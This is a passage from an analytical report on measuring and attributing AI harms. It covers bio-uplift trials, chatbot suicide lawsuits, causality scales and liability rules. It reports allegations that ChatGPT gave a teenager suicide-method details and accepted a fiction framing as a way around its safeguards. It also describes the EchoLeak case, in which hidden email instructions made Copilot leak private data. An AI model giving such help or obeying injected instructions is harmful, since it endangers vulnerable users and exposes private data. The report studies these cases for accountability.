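*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI or only the internet during eight weeks of laboratory tasks that resembled stages of making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it.

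This is another flat statistic with a detection limit, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Only nine people finished, and the 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut novices' chances by about three-quarters or multiplied them by about two and a half. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, also with a wide interval (0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

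Other trials are much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one laboratory trial with eight participants and another with ten. A pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), calls for more such studies and for researchers to share their results.

The effect is far larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from results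 like these that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

A trial also goes out of date as models improve. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations from the 153-person trial. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, even on steps that needed only a computer, so a lack of practical skill was not all that held the novices back. They also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the most consequential mistakes. A safety case for a late-2026 model therefore can't rely much on the 2025 result.

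Some developers test their model against a competitor's instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus and could use only the model they were given. Reflection found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because nobody worked without AI, so it could only have shown whether one model helps more than the other. It was also very small, and one participant's result was far from the rest.

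Even a precise estimate of uplift would be far from an estimate of harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to get from one to the other using historical cases, expert judgement and base rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts about the 153-person trial before and after its results were known. The median respondent had expected 27% of the people with AI to succeed, about five times the true figure. After respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would put the chance at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. So in their judgement, a fivefold uplift would raise the risk less than fivefold. That seems reasonable,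 since an attacker also needs materials, time and a motive, and the estimate includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

### What a flat trend adds to a safety case

Bayes' rule shows how much a flat statistic should change anyone's mind. Suppose a safety case claims that a chatbot's safeguards prevent it from adding to suicides. If the safeguards work, the trend will probably be flat, with a probability of 0.95. If they fail, the trend will probably still be flat, with a probability of 0.85, because the extra deaths are too few to notice. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

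likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.85 = 1.12

If a regulator thought the safeguards had a 50% chance of working, the flat trend would raise that to 53% (odds of 1.12 to 1). Four flat years would raise it to 61% if each year were independent evidence, but they aren't independent, because a harm that is too small to notice in one year is usually too small to notice in the next.

A rise would be more informative. It is three times as likely if the safeguards fail (0.15) as if they work (0.05), so it would lower the regulator's confidence that they work from 50% to 25%. The statistic can therefore be fairly useful for detecting failure even though the absence of a rise is almost no evidence that the safeguards work.

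The 0.85 corresponds to a specific amount of harm. Suppose the regulator counts the trend as flat unless suicides rise by more than 515, a limit that chance alone would exceed in 5% of years. If failed safeguards added 190 deaths in the second year, the trend would still look flat 85% of the time. Larger effects give very different results:

| Deaths added if safeguards fail | Chance that the trend looks flat anyway | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
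|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 500 | 52% | 1.8 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 16 | 94% |

A flat statistic is therefore informative when failure would have had a large effect. But the table accounts only for random variation. If unrelated causes also typically move the total by 1,000 deaths a year, and the regulator widens the limit to match, the likelihood ratio in the last row falls from 16 to about 1.3. For chatbots and suicide, there is also no sound prediction for the first column, because the estimate of 4 million undesired conversations in 2025 doesn't extend to deaths.

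The statistic also has to cover most of the harm, or a constant share of it, and it has to appear before other causes have had time to change it. Counts from spam filters meet these conditions fairly well. If a developer's fraud safeguards broke on a Monday and experts expected phishing emails to double within days, a flat count on Friday would be strong evidence that the experts were wrong.

Self-driving cars meet these conditions even better. The safety case mentioned earlier allowed one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without such an incident to support that claim. The American industry drove an estimated 187 million miles, or about 300 million kilometres, in 2025. A year without such an incident across the industry would therefore have been real evidence for the claim, whereas four years of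 biological statistics without an incident provide hardly any evidence for a limit of one in ten million.

### Should quiet years count for something?

Some people think this reasoning lets pessimists ignore every year in which nothing terrible happens. Cremieux's blog post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that history gives us a strong prior that private companies' products aren't dangerous enough to need pre-emptive regulation. On this view, regulators should rely on empirical data rather than vivid scenarios.

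Years without a disaster are evidence against forecasts of frequent disasters. Someone who put the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at 50% a year would have given four years without one a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and should now be much less confident in that forecast. But someone who put the chance at 1% a year would have given the same four years a probability of 96%, and has learned almost nothing from them. Most of the serious worry is about rare and very large events, so it is closer to the second forecast than the first.

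The other reply is that waiting for better data means waiting for an attack. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layers of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become "demonstrably effective". This doesn't justify every restriction, since a safeguard that blocks legitimate research does harm that regulators can measure now. But in the years without such an attack, models were weaker and had safeguards for part of the time, so those years can't show that removing safeguards from stronger models would be safe.

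## Evidence from individual cases and product comparisons

A transcript can show exactly what a chatbot told a person who died by suicide, whereas a national suicide total would not reveal that a chatbot had contributed to 100 deaths a year. A well-documented case identifies the product, often identifies the version, and establishes the order of events. It can also refute some claims without a baseline or a count of users. For example, one authentic transcript could disprove the claim in a safety case that a chatbot never discusses methods of suicide with a user who has mentioned wanting to die.

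A single case can't prove that a chatbot increases suicides overall, because it doesn't show how often similar conversations happen or how many people the chatbot helped. A national suicide total reflects the chatbot's effects on everyone it harmed or helped, but it doesn't identify those people or the product they used.

### The self-harm lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first American wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died that February after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. Garcia alleged that in the last conversation a character urged him to "come home". The company argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech under the First Amendment. The judge rejected that argument at an early stage and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's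 *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The court also treated the app as a product, which allowed claims under product liability law. Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury will decide what caused Setzer's death.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT, which he had started using for homework, later gave him details of suicide methods, told him how to hide the signs of an attempt in March, and offered to help write a note. According to Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The counts of mentions prove little, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide crisis line also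 mentions suicide.

OpenAI argues that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death (Insurance Journal, 2025). Raine had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. It also argues that his "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to the harm, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* adds that the company pointed to its rule that users under 18 need parental consent. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

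Raine's history is a serious alternative explanation, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, because people with such a history are also the ones a harmful chatbot would be most likely to affect. The referrals show that a safeguard worked some of the time. If there were about 100 referrals, each in reply to a different flagged message, they covered only just over a quarter of the 377 flagged messages. The argument about misuse concerns blame, since breaking the terms of use would not change how the replies affected the person who read them.

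Both sides are quoting from the same record. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the family quoted the chats selectively and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. This advice is reasonable and also applies to a defendant's filings.

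The number of suits has grown quickly. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) joined Raine's case with 11 others, over his father's opposition, and paused them all until a new judge took over. That judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding was still under way on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. In their petition to join the first cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the cases involved the same product and version. If the logs match that claim, the lawyers have already traced the harms to a model, which most fraud investigators fail to do.

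The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The eight states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and shared long identical passages, so the suits aren't eight independent assessments. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, which a state can usually pursue without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. One event can also produce two suits. After a man killed his mother and himself, her estate sued OpenAI in state court and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026, a judge allowed the federal case to continue, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

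No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused a user's death or injury. Rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and where. In American cases about drugs and chemicals, claimants generally have to show that the product can cause their kind of injury (general causation) and that it did so in their case (specific causation). Some courts have accepted a relative risk above 2 as evidence of specific causation, because the attributable fraction then exceeds 50% and the product more likely than not caused the injury. Nobody has a sound estimate of the relative risk of suicide for users of any chatbot, so families suing over a suicide will have to rely heavily on transcripts and expert witnesses.

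Even a verdict might not settle whether ChatGPT's replies influenced Raine. Many American courts have treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the legal chain of causation, with some exceptions. A court that applied this rule could find for OpenAI without deciding the factual question.

### How medicine grades a single case

Drug-safety specialists face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use a system from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which runs the WHO's database of suspected drug reactions. Its categories are:

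- **Certain:** the timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the event, and the event subsides when the patient stops the drug. It must also be a specific, recognised medical phenomenon and, if necessary, return when the patient takes the drug again.
- **Probable:** the timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the event subsides after the patient stops the drug.
- **Possible:** the timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping may be missing.
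- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional:** the assessor needs more data or is still examining it.
- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete or check it.

The Naranjo scale, which the pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, uses ten questions to rate how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. Each answer scores points, and unanswered questions score 0. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

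The table applies the scale to two deaths. For Raine, it uses OpenAI's account of his earlier suicidal thoughts. The other is Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family sued in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he was healthy, had no history of mental-health problems, and died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Each account comes from one side, so the scores show how the scale works and are not findings about either death.

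| Question, adapted to a chatbot | Points for yes / no | Raine | Habib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports link the product to this harm? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the harm follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when use stopped? | +1 / 0 | no answer possible | no answer possible |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 / −1 | no answer possible | no answer possible |
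| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | no answer possible | no answer possible |
| Did tests find a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | no answer possible | no answer possible |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 / 0 | not established | not established |
| Did the person react similarly to such a product before? | +1 / 0 | not established | not established |
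| Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **2 (possible)** | **5 (probable)** |

The two scores differ only because of the question about other causes, which is what the parties to such lawsuits dispute. If a court accepted that Raine's earlier troubles could not explain his death on their own, his score would also rise to 5.

The four questions that can't be answered are worth 5 of the scale's 13 points, so a death after chatbot use can score at most 8 and can never count as definite, however incriminating the transcript. Read literally, the stricter WHO-UMC system would rate both deaths no higher than "possible", because someone who has died can't recover after giving up the product.

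A grade of "possible" is also very easy to reach. Suppose a fifth of the roughly 49,000 Americans who die by suicide each year had used a chatbot in their last month, and it affected none of them. Each of those almost 10,000 deaths would score 2 for timing, 1 for confirmation and −1 for other causes, the same total as Raine. The scale ignores what the chatbot said, which is the most informative evidence in these cases. A case would earn 2 points for timing whether the chatbot had encouraged the person to die or helped with an essay.

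The question about dose can be answered in principle, because logs record how much someone used the product. But if a user's messages became both darker and more frequent, the conversations might have made the person worse, or the person might have used the chatbot more because they were already getting worse.

Cases in which the user survived are easier to grade. Tech Justice Law also represents Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis and who are now recovering. Medical records showing that their delusions faded after they stopped using it would be evidence of a response to withdrawal, and the evidence would be stronger if they had not started treatment at the same time. It would be unethical to re-expose them as a test, but some users return to a chatbot on their own, and a relapse soon afterwards would also be evidence that the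 chatbot contributed.

### Explaining a failure from the logs

Medical grading estimates how likely it is that a product caused an event. Incident analysis looks for the sequence of failures that led to it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from accident investigation to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing or running code. Much of the framework also works for an ordinary chatbot. It has three groups of causes:

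- **System factors** come from how developers built the system, such as the data, the training methods or the standing instructions.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden commands.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that an AI system has a human-like mind.

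In a case like Raine's, training that rewarded agreeable answers would be a system factor. If the chatbot overlooked an earlier message about a suicide attempt, that would be an error of observation. If it accepted a claim that questions about suicide methods were for a story, that would be an error of understanding. The family alleges that this workaround was easy. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the final reply alone may not show which occurred.

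Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have the user's messages, the developer's standing instructions, any outside material the system read, its written reasoning, its replies and its safety filters' output. Each record should include the time and model version. Investigators also need a log of changes to the system and, for agents, details of the tools the agents used. The written reasoning is useful but not conclusive, since it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

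The log of changes is particularly important for attribution. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering. An investigator who knew only that Raine had used GPT-4o that spring might blame this update, but Raine had died two weeks earlier. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the flattery. If a developer isn't sure why its model changed, outsiders are unlikely to work it out from a handful of conversations.

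Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, to show how much is missing from public accounts. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. From public information, the researchers couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Databases built from news reports contain none of the logs needed to answer such a question. Litigation can be more informative, because a court can order a company to hand over its records.

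The records may no longer exist by then. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under a 30-day limit, an investigator who began on the day Habib died would find only the last month of his three months of conversations, unless his account had saved the earlier ones.

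Investigators who have the original model, settings and messages can also rerun the conversation. This is the nearest equivalent to re-exposure in medicine, except that they re-expose the model, not the person. If they send the same final messages 1,000 times and get a dangerous reply 3 times, the original reply was a rare failure. If they get one 700 times, the safeguard hardly worked in that situation. They could repeat the test with a stronger safeguard to learn what the model would probably have written instead, but they would still have to judge what the person would have done after reading it.

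Other frameworks help to classify cases but don't grade them as medicine does. Hoffmann uses a "chain of harm", the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the injury, and counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the injury. Hoffmann also notes that some harms, such as the gradual effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents. Even a well-investigated collection of cases would not show how common those harms are.

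The closest equivalent to a medical causality grade may be a label in the GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) classification scheme. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the label marks each suggested technical cause as "known" or "potential". It indicates confidence about why the system failed, not about whether the failure caused the injury. The AI Incident Database hosts several such schemes but has not applied any of them to all its entries.

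### Comparing products within a report database

Most of the chatbot suits name OpenAI. That would be unsurprising even if every chatbot were equally dangerous, since the plaintiffs' petition cites an estimate that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT by early 2025. Other developers are now defendants too. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a suit about a 13-year-old who used Gemini on a school laptop. A fair comparison would ideally divide the harm from each product by its use, but the usage figures are often secret.

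Drug regulators have a method that avoids this problem. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix about the others in the same database. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about chatbot A, of which 40 concern self-harm, and 300 about all other chatbots, of which 30 concern self-harm:

- A: 40 ÷ 200 = 20%
- others: 30 ÷ 300 = 10%
- PRR = 20% ÷ 10% = 2

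Self-harm makes up twice as large a share of the reports about A. If A had twice as many users and therefore twice as many reports of every kind, the self-harm share would be 80 ÷ 400 and the ratio would still be 2. The same would be true if A's users were more inclined to complain about everything.

A common rule in drug safety flags a product for investigation if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared test for chance gives at least 4. Here the test gives about 10, so the rule would flag A. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3.1.

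Now suppose a newspaper publishes a long article about self-harm among A's users, and 40 more people report cases from previous years. Nothing about the chatbot has changed:

- A: 80 ÷ 240 = 33%
- others: 30 ÷ 300 = 10%
- PRR = 33% ÷ 10% = 3.3

The new ratio lies outside the earlier interval, and the chi-squared statistic rises from about 10 to 45. These tests account only for chance, so they make a spurious increase caused by publicity look more convincing. An analyst can partly correct for the publicity by using the date of each harm instead of the date of the report, or by excluding reports filed after the article.

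The ratio can also fall because complaints about other problems have risen, which makes A look safer on self-harm even if self-harm reports haven't dropped. If A started giving terrible tax advice and 200 users complained about it, self-harm would make up 40 of 400 reports and the ratio would drop to 1. The ratio also depends on which competitors are chosen. A companion app will have a high ratio next to a coding assistant, since few people discuss their despair with the latter, so the analyst should compare it with other companion apps.

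No published study appears to have calculated this ratio for AI incidents by developer. The AI Incident Database lists alleged developers, so someone could try, but many entries give only a placeholder for an unknown developer of deepfake or voice-cloning technology. Nobody seems to have published what proportion of entries lack a named developer.

Missing developer names could change the result considerably. Suppose the invented database also has 100 reports that name no developer, five of which concern self-harm. If all 100 involved A, its self-harm share would be 45 ÷ 300, or 15%, and the ratio would be 1.5. If they all involved other products, the ratio would be about 2.3. The names are also not missing at random. A bereaved family can usually find the chatbot on a phone, but the victim of a cloned voice has no idea which software produced it, so leaving out the unknown entries removes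 mostly fraud and deepfakes. If A's software was used for much of that fraud, its self-harm ratio would come out too high.

Comparisons also depend on how incidents are counted. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no agreement on whether a repeated failure, or harm from one model to many people, is one incident or many. If editors merge 20 similar self-harm cases about A into one entry but list each case about its rivals separately, they will lower A's ratio even though the underlying cases are the same.

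At best, a regulator can use the ratio to decide where to look first. It doesn't estimate how many people a product harmed, and a value of 2 doesn't mean that A doubles a user's risk of self-harm.

### Putting the evidence together

In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine considerations for deciding whether an association is causal. Researchers can use them to combine evidence from cases, comparisons and trends, none of which is convincing alone. The table applies them to the claim that ChatGPT has contributed to suicides.

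| Consideration | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Strength: is the association large? | No sound estimate of relative risk |
| Consistency: do different sources agree? | The lawsuits describe similar events, but lawyers selected them and drafted some together |
| Specificity: is the harm peculiar to the exposure? | No, suicide has many causes |
| Temporality: did the exposure come first? | Yes for the deaths, but OpenAI says Raine's suicidal thoughts came before he used ChatGPT |
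| Gradient: does more exposure bring more harm? | Logs could show a pattern, but distress may also increase use |
| Plausibility: is there a credible mechanism? | Yes, if the quoted replies are representative |
| Coherence: does the claim fit other knowledge? | National totals are compatible with no effect or with hundreds of deaths |
| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the harm? | No study of an outage, ban or safeguard has measured suicides |
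| Analogy: do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Sensational news coverage of suicides can lead to more of them |

Most of the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to deaths comes from transcripts, which bear on timing and mechanism. The evidence is weakest on strength of association and experiment, which would require comparing groups of people. It is therefore plausible that ChatGPT contributed to some deaths, but there is no basis yet for estimating how many. The case against GPT-4o in particular is weaker than the case against chatbots in general, because a credible mechanism or an analogy with news coverage also applies to other chatbots.

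Hill gave no weights for the nine considerations and didn't regard any of them as proof, so two reasonable people can apply them to the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Most epidemiologists now treat temporality as essential, since a cause can't follow its effect. The approach works best for very large effects. Heavy smokers had many times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, and it was hard to think of a hidden difference between the groups big enough to explain that. If a chatbot's users had a suicide rate 20% higher than non-users, the whole difference could easily be due to distressed people being more likely to use it.

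The nine answers may also share a source of error. One prominent news story can prompt several lawsuits, raise the proportional reporting ratio and lead families to describe their experiences in similar terms. An analyst might then mistake the story's effects for agreement between independent sources. Conversations from before the first lawsuits avoid some of this problem, because neither the users nor the developer knew what a court would later look for.

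## Dividing a trend among several developers

When several AI models contribute to a rise in harm, their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. In the earlier example of 20,000 fraudsters who could switch between two models, removing either model alone would prevent 1,000 frauds, while removing both would prevent 10,000. If a court held each developer responsible only for the frauds that removing its model would have prevented, 8,000 of the 10,000 would be assigned to no one. To assign them all, the court would need a rule for dividing them between the developers.

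### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together. If contributors arrive one at a time, the effect each one adds depends on who is already there. A contributor's Shapley value is the average effect it adds over every possible order of arrival.

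In the fraud example, there would be 10,000 frauds with no AI, 19,000 with one model and 20,000 with both. For model A:

- A arrives first: 19,000 − 10,000 = 9,000
- A arrives second: 20,000 − 19,000 = 1,000
- Shapley value: (9,000 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 5,000

The value for model B is also 5,000, so the two shares add up to 10,000.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) proves that only one way of dividing a total satisfies a particular set of axioms. In plain terms, the shares must add up to the total, contributors who always add the same amount must get the same share, and one who never adds anything must get nothing. The shares for two separate harms must also add up to the share for both harms combined. These are principles of fairness, and no data on fraud could prove them right or wrong. Other rules give different answers from the same facts:

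| Rule | A's share | B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that the model's absence would prevent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Added effect in order of release, if A came first | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Shapley value | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Every fraud committed with the model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. If B's developer sells the same model under two names and the analyst counts each name as a separate contributor, A's Shapley value falls from 5,000 to about 3,667, even though the frauds are the same.

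The calculation requires an estimate of the harm for every combination of models. Two models have four combinations (including neither), ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a quick way to calculate similar shares for losses that spread through a network, but analysts would still have to estimate the harm for every other combination, because they can observe only the world in which all the models are on the market. The 5,000 is therefore the share A's developer should bear if one accepts the axioms, the list of contributors and the guesses about what fraudsters would otherwise have done, rather than a count of the frauds that A caused.

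### Market-share liability

Courts have had to divide harm among companies before. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a claim over DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages, which could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Judith Sindell said it had given her a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and by the time she sued, nobody could tell which company had made the pills her mother took.

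Three decades earlier, the same court had ruled on a case in which two hunters fired carelessly in a man's direction and one shot hit his eye. Both had to pay because neither could prove that the shot was not his.

The judges did not extend that rule to Sindell's case, because she had sued only a few of the 200 makers and the one responsible might not be among them. They decided that she could sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

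Over many cases, this rule makes each company pay roughly the right total. If a company with 20% of the market pays 20% of each of 1,000 equal claims, it pays the equivalent of 200 full claims, about the number of injuries its pills caused. But in any single case, as the dissenting judge objected, the company is probably paying for an injury its pills did not cause.

Market-share liability has not spread far. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that a maker with 10% of national DES sales did not have a substantial share. *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, by Reed Smith, a law firm that defends manufacturers, lists courts that refused to apply the rule to cigarettes and asbestos. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) is more optimistic and includes the rule among the traditional doctrines that AI has not displaced.

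AI-assisted fraud resembles the DES cases in that the victim usually can't identify the maker, but AI models aren't interchangeable. Suppose model A has 70% of all use and helps with 2% of fraudulent requests, while model B has 30% and helps with 20%. If fraudsters divide their requests between the models as other users do, then out of every 1,000 fraudulent requests:

- A helps with 700 × 2% = 14
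- B helps with 300 × 20% = 60

Model A gives 19% of the help, but market-share liability would hold its developer liable for 70% of the harm. Legal scholars have suggested adjusting market shares for differences in risk, for example by using test data on vaccines. Red-team results could serve the same purpose for AI. But fraudsters prefer the model that refuses them least often, so even the adjusted figure would probably be too high for A. Market shares are also hard to establish when developers keep usage figures secret and nobody counts the copies of downloadable models in use.

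### Doubling the risk

Some American courts, as mentioned earlier, accept a relative risk above 2 as evidence that a product more likely than not caused an injury. Suppose 300 users of a chatbot suffer an injury that also occurs among people who don't use it. If a court relies on the doubling test alone:

- relative risk of 1.5: the chatbot caused 100 of the injuries, and nobody gets any compensation
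- relative risk of 3: the chatbot caused 200 of the injuries, and all 300 people get full compensation

A proportional rule would give each person a third of the damages in the first case and two-thirds in the second, so the developer would pay for about as much harm as it caused. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) describes the same idea for climate change. If warming triples the risk of a flood, those who contributed to the warming would be liable for two-thirds of the damage.

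The doubling test is particularly hard for victims to meet when several products contribute. In the fraud example, the two models together raise the number of frauds from 10,000 to 20,000, so the chance that a given fraud would not have happened without AI is 50%, just short of "more likely than not". The chance that it would not have happened without model A is 1,000 in 20,000, or 5%. A victim with only these figures, even accurate ones, would lose against either developer.

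Relative risk is also an average. A value of 1.5 could reflect a large effect on a few vulnerable users and none on everyone else, so a claimant with an incriminating transcript may have a much stronger case than the average suggests.

### Dividing the damage from heatwaves

Climate scientists have estimated how much individual companies contributed to a worldwide harm. Callahan and Mankin simulated the climate with and without each fossil-fuel producer's emissions. They used the difference in warming to estimate how much hotter each region's five hottest days of the year became, and how much income was lost as a result. They estimated that extreme heat caused by the emissions of 111 producers cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. They put Chevron's share at about $2 trillion, with a range of $0.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion.

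In this case the separate effects nearly add up to the combined effect, because losses rise almost in proportion to emissions. Each extra percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion in losses. Investor-owned and state-owned producers each account for about $14 trillion of the $28 trillion.

Because the probability of a heatwave doesn't rise in proportion to warming, *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) averages two estimates for each of 180 fossil-fuel and cement producers. One is the effect of removing that producer from the actual world, and the other is the effect of adding it to a world without any of the 180. With only two contributors, this average is the Shapley value, and in the fraud example it gives (1,000 + 9,000) ÷ 2 = 5,000. With more than two, it leaves out the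 cases where a contributor is added after some of the others but not all of them, so the shares may not add up exactly to the total. The researchers checked this and dropped one heatwave for which the parts did not match the total.

Across the remaining 213 heatwaves, the producers' emissions accounted for about half the increase in intensity since the late nineteenth century. Even the smallest producer's emissions were enough to make 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Scientific American cautions that many estimates for individual companies are very uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are rare.

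Researchers can attribute shares of global warming to individual companies because they can estimate each company's emissions from its production records. Greenhouse gases also mix in the atmosphere, so a tonne of carbon dioxide from one company's oil warms the planet as much as a tonne from another's. No comparable records exist for the misuse of AI models, and the harm done by a million requests varies between models because some refuse most fraudsters and others refuse hardly any.

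The climate estimates also leave out substitution. Callahan and Mankin hold the world oil trade constant, which assumes that nobody else would have sold more oil if Chevron had sold none. An analyst who made the same assumption about fraud would assign 10,000 frauds to each model, for a total of 20,000, which is twice the models' joint effect.

Even with good measurements, someone has to decide when to start counting. Callahan and Mankin find that a company responsible for 5% of emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. A court might similarly count harm from an AI model's release, or only from the day the developer learned of a way around the safeguards.

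When Quilcaille's study came out, no court had penalised emitters for causing climate change, according to Gizmodo. Quilcaille said that a scientist can show what each company contributed but can't assign legal responsibility.

### From the base developer to the user

Both climate studies count the emissions from burning a company's oil as the company's own, although motorists and power stations burn most of it. Anyone who assigns AI harm has to make a similar choice about the supply chain. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a second company fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, and a third hosts it. A fourth company builds a writing app on it through an API, and a user of the app defrauds 100 people. If removing any one of these five parties would have prevented the frauds, each party's separate effect is 100 victims, and the five effects add up to 500. The separate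 effects of companies in a chain can therefore add up to more than the total harm, whereas those of competing models tend to add up to less.

The Shapley value assigns 20 frauds to each of the five. These shares at least add up to 100, but the company that deliberately removed the refusals gets the same share as a host that may have known nothing about it. A court would presumably want to consider their conduct.

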